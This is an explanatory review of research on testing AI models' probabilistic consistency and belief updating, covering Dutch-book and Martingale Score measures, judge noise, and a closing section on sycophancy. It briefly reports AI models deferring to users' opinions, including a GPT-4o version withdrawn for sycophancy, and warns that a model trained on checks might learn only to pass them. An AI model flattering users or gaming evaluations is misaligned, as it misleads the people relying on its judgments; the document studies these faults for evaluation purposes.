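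Programmers have long tested software by checking how its outputs relate to one another when they don't know the correct output. Other researchers had already tested machine-learning models this way. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used a broader range of logical rules and concentrated on judgments that humans cannot easily check. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x. The evaluator needs a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. The model is consistent if, for all inputs,

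P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For instance, P might be "the second question is the negation of the first" and Q might be "the two probabilities add up to 1". One counterexample proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a model can pass many checks and still be inconsistent.

Chess engines were the natural first subject because they already play far better than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish 15.1, converting their evaluations to a common scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An engine's evaluation should stay the same if someone rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling, or swaps the two sides' pieces and the player to move. It should hardly change after a player makes the only legal move or the move the engine recommends. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.05 and by more than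 0.5.

| Check | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.05 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |

The two engines' figures are not directly comparable, because Stockfish more readily rates a game as certainly won or lost. Large failures were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put Black's chance at zero after that move was played. An algorithm designed to search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

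Chess engines of similar playing strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues set up two versions of Stockfish to be about as strong as Leela. One evaluated positions with a neural network, and the other used older handwritten rules but searched about fifty times as many positions. Playing the recommended move changed the first version's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 5.1 percent of cases and the second's in 1.6 percent. The additional search probably explains the difference, since the handwritten version was no more consistent than the other when both searched the same number of positions.

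In the forecasting test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered questions about events years ahead, such as whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. Each consistency violation was scored from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.2 counted as strong. In the negation check, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should sum to 1. The score is how far the sum is from 1, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.1, below the threshold for a strong violation.

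| Check | What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the answer the same | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, the 100-meter world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

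GPT-4 did much better on the three simple checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule. When the researchers repeated the same question instead of paraphrasing it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations, so randomness in the answers explains only a small part of the inconsistency.

In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, each with several altered versions of their criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The rate may be low because each case had only a few facts, which makes it easy to follow a simple rule. The test measures only consistency, so a judge who denied everyone bail would pass it.

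A second legal model, built on the language model BERT, decided whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

A failed check proves an error only if the relation holds between the true answers. A paraphrase may subtly change a question's meaning, so Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand. The checks also assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and Fluri and colleagues warn that some forecasts do. For example, a bank might ask a model whether a firm will fail if it gets a loan, and then act on the answer.

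### What a contradiction is worth to a trader

The negation score treats the pair 0.5 and 0.6 the same as the pair 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums miss 1 by 0.1. But an error of a few points is more serious near certainty, because a 1 in 100 chance is very different from a 1 in 10 chance. The scores for different checks also have no common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir et al., 2024) solved both problems by measuring every violation as the profit a trader could make from it.

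The trader may replace the model's probability F with another probability p. This earns ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't, as in a prediction market with logarithmic scoring. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event x and its negation ¬x, it is

V = −2 ln[√(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x))]

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader does best by moving them to about 0.55 and 0.45, which earns 0.01 whatever the outcome. For 0.89 and 0.01, the guaranteed profit is 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the profit was at least 0.01. Their second measure was based on how far a set of forecasts is from what repeated simulations of a single consistent world would produce.

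They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked the forecasters each question separately. The forecasters included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1. The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check on the forecasting-site questions. The last two columns show the correlation across forecasters between average trading profit and Brier score. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

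| Rule | o1-mini failed | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A and its paraphrase have equal probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
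| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks on conditional probabilities, in the eighth and ninth rows, predicted accuracy best. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. The correlation of 0.92 is probably higher than an evaluator could expect elsewhere, because it is the highest of many correlations from the same small group of forecasters.

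Models that do better on one task also tend to do better on other tasks. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. All the consistency checks together tracked the Brier scores only slightly better than MMLU did.

The checks work on questions whose answers are years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used them to test a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to forecast events whose outcomes were already known. After training, the trader's profit from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the check for "A and B", but the model got worse on negation. The training did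 not reward consistency, so the overall improvement is some evidence that the model had learned to forecast better, though nobody can score its 2028 forecasts yet.

### Newer models

By late 2026, models still contradicted themselves, but mostly when people asked them related questions separately. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received sixty days of returns for an unnamed share and estimated the chances of 14 events the next day, in separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the most profitable Dutch book against the answers.

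In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. By staking a third of a dollar on each of the three events, a trader could guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.91), but the size of the differences in incoherence was a very poor guide to the size of the differences in accuracy. The accuracy figures are also less reliable than the profit figures, because several of the models finished training after the test period and may have seen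 the outcomes.

In further experiments by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, so its contradictions were not random. But they did depend on how the researchers asked. The answers became less coherent if the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70 percent or that they felt optimistic, and some irrelevant remarks raised the trader's profit about tenfold. When the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the profit almost vanished.

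This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were excellent at keeping their probabilities consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. A model that sees related outcomes together can make their probabilities consistent, but people who use a model for advice usually ask about one event at a time.

For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the same method found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the next-day figure. The profits did not grow between two and ten years.

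Language models make much cruder errors in chess. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of pawnless positions that differed only by a 180-degree rotation of the board. No model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6 percent of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal. Averaging only over the pairs that a model evaluated would have hidden most of these failures.

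Hu and colleagues describe a replication of another team's consistency tests on the chess engine Stockfish. In the replication, Stockfish was much more consistent when it had time to search deeper, and for each position there was a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared.

### When two experts disagree

Disagreement between two judges can also reveal mistakes, because two different answers to a question with one correct answer can't both be right. Agreement doesn't show whether the judges are right, since both could be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel builds a theory on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025). His *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies it to AI systems, with two models grading a third. Without such a method, developers who use one model to check another would need a third to check the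 second, and so on without end.

The theory can rule out some results even when the evaluator knows only how often a model gave each answer. Suppose a model labels four of ten items A and six B, and the answer key contains seven As. Exactly three of its As and one of its Bs cannot be correct, because the other five items it labeled B would be true As, leaving only two true As for it to have labeled correctly. Before seeing the labels, the evaluator has 286 possible combinations of the answer key's totals and the model's number of correct As and Bs. The counts of four and six reduce these to 35. These still include a perfect score and a score of zero, so an evaluator can never prove from a single judge's counts alone that the judge made a mistake.

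When two judges answer the same questions separately, at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 20 percent of the questions, at least one of them must be wrong on 10 percent or more of the questions.

Corrada-Emmanuel lists 25 comparisons of chatbot answers in which GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each picked the better answer or called a tie. They disagreed on 11, so they made at least 11 errors between them, and one of them made at least six. They made 24 errors when measured against the majority vote of human experts. Ten of those were on five comparisons where GPT-4 and the panel gave the same wrong answer, and counting disagreements can never detect such errors.

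The logic also can't show that a correct answer exists. In the full collection these comparisons come from, human experts agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time, so either some experts made mistakes or some comparisons have no right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should report how accurate the experts could have been, given their disagreements.

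### Removing contradictions without learning anything

If consistent models are usually more accurate, making a model more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it wrote a negation or paraphrase, asked GPT-4o-mini both the original question and the new one, and answered with the price the trader would have set. For example, a forecast of 0.6, with 0.5 for the negation, became about 0.55.

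The system became more consistent on the check it used, especially when it repeated the procedure several times, but it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

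A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes the tests on sequences of forecasts and also satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and weighted averages. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be hard without a consistent picture of the world, but they warn that a model trained on the checks might learn only to pass them. They suggest having a second model generate new checks that it predicts the first will fail.

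*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses contradictions between forecasts to improve them. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it ForecastBench questions along with related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1 percent and by at least 5 percent. They compared several ways of correcting its forecasts. In the table, negative numbers are improvements, and the last column covers rules about probabilities that must add up to 1.

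| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use a trained model that reads the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The first two methods removed every contradiction, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some contradictions. Its advantage came largely from the written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7 percent.

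A model's reasoning can help correct inconsistent forecasts. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a win by at least 1 percent after reading an old poll, and 0.6 to a win by at least 5 percent after finding a new one. The first probability shouldn't be lower than the second. Moving both to 0.55 would remove the contradiction. Someone who noticed the contradiction and read the reasoning would instead see that the first forecast missed the new poll, and use that poll to raise that forecast above 0.6.

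### Coherent and false

A perfectly coherent forecaster can believe almost anything. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent. No trader could build a Dutch book against this forecaster, but the forecaster would lose every bet on an ordinary day. A model can also lie consistently, and one that handles new evidence badly may still give coherent answers at any one moment.

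Looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature of a model's internal activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth should. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's conditions as well as knowledge does. For example, whether a character in a story believes a statement also tends to flip when someone negates it. In their experiments, this method and similar ones seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent.

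*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) responds to the objection that training a model to agree with itself might lead it to a conspiracy theory. The argument is that the model has already learned so much from its training text that most false belief systems would conflict with it. This is plausible for the belief that the moon landing was faked, which contradicts an enormous written record. The argument is weaker for open questions, where the text contains little that would contradict a false answer, and weakest where the text repeats a mistaken expert consensus.

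Matrix multiplication is again an example. Suppose that in 2025 one model gave a probability of 0.95 to ω = 2 and 0.05 to ω > 2, and gave consistent probabilities to everything mathematicians knew followed from either. It would have passed every check anyone could have written. A second model that gave 0.4 to ω = 2 and 0.5 to ω > 2 would have failed the simplest check, that the two probabilities sum to 1. Yet since ω is 9/4, the second model's forecasts were much closer to the truth.

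## 2024 to 2026: testing how language models change their minds

A model whose current answers pass every consistency check can still respond badly to new evidence. From 2024, researchers tested whether they could predict which way a model's beliefs would move, which should be impossible if the beliefs satisfy the martingale property. Two groups found violations, but one concluded that models revise their beliefs too little and the other that they revise them too readily.

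### Learning from invented patients

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training. Many researchers had described this as Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs by the rules of probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested that description in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*.

In their example, a drug trial has 100 patients, and results are in for the first 50. A model could predict the next patient's result straight from those 50. Alternatively, it could invent results for several more patients, add them to the record as if they were real, and then predict. The invented results contain no information, so the prediction should stay the same when averaged over many inventions. With z₁ to zₙ for the real results,

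p(zₙ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every k. Suppose 30 of the 50 patients recovered. Someone who began by treating every recovery rate as equally likely now gives the next patient a 31/52 chance of recovery, or 59.6 percent. An invented recovery would raise the following prediction to 60.4 percent and an invented failure would lower it to 58.5. Weighted by their chances, these average 59.6. If a model's average prediction shifts, it has learned something from its own inventions. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

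The test used coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases. The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins. Failures became frequent when the models generated 100 more. Every model tested on the bell-curve numbers clearly failed except GPT-3.5, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the texts.

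Small errors are more likely to occur in longer sequences. A model with a 1 percent chance of making an error at each toss it invents has a 22 percent chance of making one within 25 tosses and a 63 percent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues mostly kept the sequences short because any model that only approximates the rules would fail a long enough test.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, object to treating such failures as a yes-or-no refutation. In a related fault, a model's predictions change when someone reorders the examples, and they measured how much this reduces predictive accuracy. By their measure, the predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to those of someone who copies the observed frequencies. After three heads in three tosses, for instance, a copier would be certain of a fourth, while a Bayesian who began by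 treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely would give it an 80 percent chance. The difference was largest with few examples.

### The Martingale Score

People seldom ask a chatbot for advice on coin tosses. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, designed a test for open-ended questions, including ones with no known answer. The evaluator records a model's belief before and after some reasoning, does this for many questions, and fits a straight line:

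Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

Here b is the earlier belief, Δb is the change that follows, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A rational updater's changes in belief can't be predicted, even from its starting belief, so it scores zero on average. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, and a negative score means the reverse. For example, if the score is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 stay where they are on average, then beliefs of 0.8 rise by 0.03 on average and beliefs of 0.2 fall by 0.03.

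The score misses some predictable changes. If a model's beliefs always rose by 0.1, the next change would be predictable, but the line would be flat and the score would be zero. The rise would appear in β₀, which the score leaves out.

Models' own confidence figures are unreliable, so He and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, act as a judge. It received the question and the full reasoning, divided into steps, and filled in a probability after each step. They instructed it to give its own assessment, using only the text up to that point. The score therefore tracks how convincing the reasoning looks to a reader at each step, and may miss beliefs that the first model doesn't express.

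The questions came from three domains. The forecasting questions were from Metaculus and Polymarket. The value-laden questions were from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. For paper review, the model played a conference official who decides whether to accept a paper after reading its abstract and reviews.

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They tested each model under three conditions: with no special instruction, when told to question its own opinion, and when told to argue only for its existing belief. Across three domains, this made 54 setups in which a model reasoned step by step (chain of thought). The score was positive in 51.

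| Domain | Average score per reasoning step | Setups with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 |
| Value-laden questions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 |

Even small scores can build up, because each applies to a single step. Suppose beliefs of 0.5 stay at 0.5 on average and the slope is the same at every step. After ten steps, a belief of 0.60 would reach about 0.64 with the average score for forecasting questions and 0.77 with the average for value-laden questions.

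The paper-review average treats negative scores as positive; with their signs kept, it is about 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper review when models were told to argue only for their existing belief. That instruction should have produced the most entrenchment, so the score can't be a simple measure of stubbornness in this domain. Telling models to question their own opinions barely lowered the average score overall, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

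He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, was less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

### Entrenchment and accuracy

Forecasting questions eventually resolve, so He and colleagues could check whether entrenched models were less accurate. They compared the absolute value of each setup's Martingale Score with its Brier score. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. The association remained after they adjusted for differences between models, instructions and other features of the setups.

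This is useful support, but it comes from forecasters who knew very little. A forecaster with almost no information loses accuracy by moving away from 0.5, so a model in that position will score badly if it becomes more confident as it reasons. A well-informed but underconfident model might gain accuracy by doing the same. The earlier point about wrong starting beliefs also applies here, since underconfident ones produce a positive slope even if every update is correct. He and colleagues themselves found that reasoning tended to move beliefs slightly closer to the truth.

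The link between the score and accuracy did not hold in paper review. He et al. suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the right answer. In a 2021 experiment, two committees' decisions on the same papers had a correlation of only 0.58. This explanation is plausible, but forecasting is still the only domain where the score is linked to accuracy. The value-laden questions, which had the highest scores, have no answer key.

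*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for entrenchment, called "hypothesis lock-in". In this account, a language model starts with a first guess, often unexamined. Each later word depends on the words before it, and words that contradict the guess are unlikely to follow. The reasoning then mostly elaborates on the first guess, even though it looks like a search for the answer.

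### Models that choose experiments

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite fault when models received new data. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven published collections of laboratory results, such as the yields of a chemical reaction under different conditions. Each model had to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions. In each of ten rounds, it chose three to ten experiments, and the researchers gave it the results from the collection.

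A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the model's reasoning in each round. For every option, such as a particular solvent, it estimated the probability the model gave to that option being in the best combination. Akke and colleagues then calculated the Martingale Score and excess movement. They left one collection out of this analysis because the judge could not assign beliefs clearly.

The models overreacted on all six remaining collections, with negative scores and beliefs that moved more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. The first results caused about three times as much movement as a typical later round, as if the models had discarded most of their prior beliefs.

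The model also overreacted when Akke and colleagues hid the chemistry and had it choose among meaningless labels, such as makes of car and kinds of tree. Overconfident starting beliefs about chemistry could produce the earlier pattern, but they don't explain this result, because the model had no relevant knowledge to discard.

To test whether a model's reasoning reflects what it will do, Akke and colleagues estimated a second set of beliefs from the experiments the model chose, assuming that it picks options it thinks are good. The stated and acted-on beliefs had a correlation of 0.759, and both showed overreaction. The correlation may be too high, because the reasoning often included the final choices, which the judge could see. But in 35 percent of rounds, an option with the highest stated belief was not among those choices, so the judge was not just copying them. When Akke and colleagues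 compared ranks instead of the probabilities themselves, the correlation was 0.55.

### Noise that looks like overreaction

Akke and colleagues also found that a perfectly rational model will seem to overreact if the judge makes random errors. Suppose the model's belief stays at 0.60, but the judge first reads it as 0.70. The next reading will be 0.60 on average, so the belief appears to fall. If the first reading is 0.50, the belief appears to rise. Readings that tend to move back like this produce a negative score.

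To work out the size of the effect, write the judge's reading as b = β + e, where β is the true belief and e is an error with variance σ². Errors are independent of the true beliefs and of one another. The measured change from one round to the next is

Δb = Δβ + e′ − e

where e′ is the error in the later reading. The earlier error e raises the starting belief b and lowers the measured change Δb by the same amount. This adds −σ² to the covariance of b and Δb. For a rational model, the true change Δβ is uncorrelated with β, so −σ² is all that remains. The slope is this covariance divided by the variance of the readings:

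measured slope = −σ² / (Var(β) + σ²)

If true beliefs have a variance of 0.09 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.01/0.10 = −0.10. Errors would then typically be ten percentage points, enough to create a false appearance of overreaction as large as the entrenchment He and colleagues reported for value-laden questions.

Random errors also inflate movement. Each measured change contains two errors, each with variance σ², which together add 2σ² to the expected squared change. Their effects on the measured fall in uncertainty cancel. Augenblick and Rabin had worked out this inflation for human forecasts, but they used it to judge how large the errors would have to be to explain the excess movement, not to correct the statistic. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, found the problem while checking Akke and colleagues' code for bugs, but the fix it proposed did not remove all the bias.

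Akke and colleagues corrected the slope by using the reading from one round earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The error in bₜ₋₁ does not appear in bₜ or in Δbₜ, so on average it has no effect on either covariance. For movement, they estimated the noise from consecutive changes. An error that raises one measured change lowers the next, so noise makes consecutive changes negatively correlated, and the strength of that correlation shows how much to subtract. A model that overreacts and then corrects itself produces the same negative correlation, so the correction may remove some real overreaction, but that makes the remaining evidence stronger.

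They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that updates its beliefs perfectly, after adding about as much noise as they had estimated for the judge.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction | Rational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.0352 | +0.0021 | 0 |
| Excess movement | +0.0241 | −0.0013 | 0 |

The uncorrected score was close to the −0.0397 that the formula predicts, and neither corrected figure differed significantly from zero. The language models' overreaction remained after the same corrections.

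The corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. The errors would be correlated if the judge misread a model's style in the same way each time. If half of each error carried over to the next reading, a rational model's corrected slope would be about −0.03 instead of zero, given the variances used above. That is much closer to zero than −0.10, but it would still make a rational model look slightly overreactive.

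### Thinking and learning

The noise formula can't explain He and colleagues' result, because independent errors push the slope down and theirs was positive. If their judge made errors like those in the example, the true entrenchment was greater than they reported. A measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true one of

(0.037 × 0.10 + 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.15

But their judge may have made another kind of error. It had the whole argument in front of it when it filled in the early beliefs. If it let the ending influence them, despite its instructions, its early figures would already lean in the direction of the later change. Suppose each early figure lies a fraction λ of the way from the true early belief to the later one. If true early beliefs have variance V and true changes have variance v, a rational model would have a measured slope of

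λ(1 − λ)v / (V + λ²v)

If V is 0.09, λ is one half, and changes are about 0.1 in either direction, the slope is +0.03. If the changes are about 0.2, it is +0.10. Hindsight of this kind could therefore produce scores as large as the reported ones, though a λ of one half would be a serious failure to follow instructions. He and colleagues compared the judge with two people, whose readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. But the people had the same task, so they could have made the same mistake. An evaluator could rule out hindsight by showing the judge one step at a time.

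Both results could be correct. He and colleagues studied models that thought about a question without receiving new information, while Akke and colleagues studied models that received experimental results in every round. A model could talk itself into an opinion in the first setting and still abandon it too quickly in the second. But the studies also used different models, questions and judges, so comparing them can't show that new data explains the different results. That would take an experiment with the same models and the same judge, with and without new data.

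What the martingale property requires is less obvious when a model is only thinking. A perfect reasoner would have no reason to change its mind without new evidence. A limited one can discover things by working through a problem, but it should still not be able to predict which way its belief will move. It is difficult to identify which belief in the model's text this requirement applies to. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a model's current answer is correct from the chance that its final answer will be. An accurate forecast of the final answer's correctness must obey the martingale property whether further thinking helps or hurts, but the chance that the current answer is correct need not, since it should rise if thinking helps.

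In one experiment, researchers interrupted a small model's reasoning on mathematics problems at 90 points where it had a correct answer, and inserted a remark that the answer was wrong, along with a false replacement. The model was right only 32 percent of the time when made to answer immediately, but 94 percent of the time when allowed to continue, about as often as without the remark. A judge who read the text just after the remark would have recorded a sharp drop in accuracy followed by a predictable recovery, while a good forecast of the final answer would hardly have changed.

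### New evidence, weak and strong

New data does not always make models overreact. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models news from after their training ended. The models often moved their forecasts in the right direction, but by much less than human forecasters did. Human forecasts are an imperfect standard, because the volunteers' forecasts in Augenblick and Rabin's data moved 20 percent too much.

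By contrast, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports overreaction in a model that saw 40 past values of a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. When the model revised a forecast upward, the new forecast tended to be too high. The overreaction appeared in all six versions of the experiment and was strongest when changes in the series were temporary and the latest value was little help in predicting later ones.

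The strength of the evidence might explain the difference. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. A few noisy laboratory results are weak evidence about thousands of possible combinations, and so is one value of a series that soon returns to its average. A news report that bears directly on a forecast can be strong evidence. This explanation is only a conjecture, because none of the three studies varied the strength of evidence while keeping everything else the same.

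When researchers know the correct update, they can measure the error directly. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of a conversation. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts and sometimes matched the correct probabilities, but they did not reliably use what they had inferred to make better predictions.

The newest models do much better when they can work the problem out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on a game of twenty questions and a world of fictional proteins, where the researchers set the starting probabilities and the rules linking proteins to test results. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could run code, they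 also came close to the correct probabilities on problems that have no exact formula.

The models in Akke and colleagues' study also reasoned but still overreacted. The likely difference is that they weren't told how much weight to give each laboratory result. Real research questions don't come with that information either, so skill at applying Bayes' rule may not help a model much if it misjudges the evidence.

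### Agreeing with the user

A model may also change its mind to side with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. The Martingale Score does not distinguish this from other causes. He and colleagues briefly tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for being sycophantic. With no special instruction, it scored 0.070 on value-laden questions, and a version from a week later scored 0.067.

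Sycophancy is hard to measure because an opinion can be evidence. If a user predicts that a negotiation will fail, a rational adviser may have good reason to think failure more likely. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated sycophancy from this kind of rational updating by using three versions of each question. One contained only neutral evidence, one added that another person expected a particular outcome, and one added that the user expected it. The difference between the last two shows how much more a model defers to an opinion because it is the user's.

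They used questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. The table shows changes in log-odds, the scale on which 0 is a probability of 50 percent. The last column shows what a belief of 50 percent would become with the user's effect alone.

| Model | Another person's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's | User's effect, starting from 50% |
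|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 52% |

The control matters most for GPT-4o mini. Its belief moved by about 0.40 when the user gave an opinion, but most of that shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. Without the control, the test would have overstated the model's sycophancy about fivefold. Even the remaining shift doesn't prove sycophancy, because a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

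Atwell and colleagues also asked whether sycophancy made the models less rational. They had each model estimate the probability of an outcome X, and the probability of the evidence E if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that the model should hold after seeing the evidence:

P(X given E) = P(E given X)P(X) / [P(E given X)P(X) + P(E given not X)P(not X)]

If a model gives X a probability of 0.5, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.6 when X is true and 0.3 when X is false, it should raise its probability for X to 0.67 after seeing the evidence. This check needs no answer key because all the numbers come from the model. It would work for the merit of an argument as well as for a forecast.

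Sycophancy generally increased the error when a model had moved too far toward the user's opinion, and reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. For example, if a model's estimate is 0.55 but should be 0.67, sycophancy that raises it to 0.65 makes it more accurate. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason. This pattern is largely arithmetic, because any push in the right direction helps unless it goes too far. Their standard doesn't treat the user's opinion as evidence, so it counts some reasonable deference as error.

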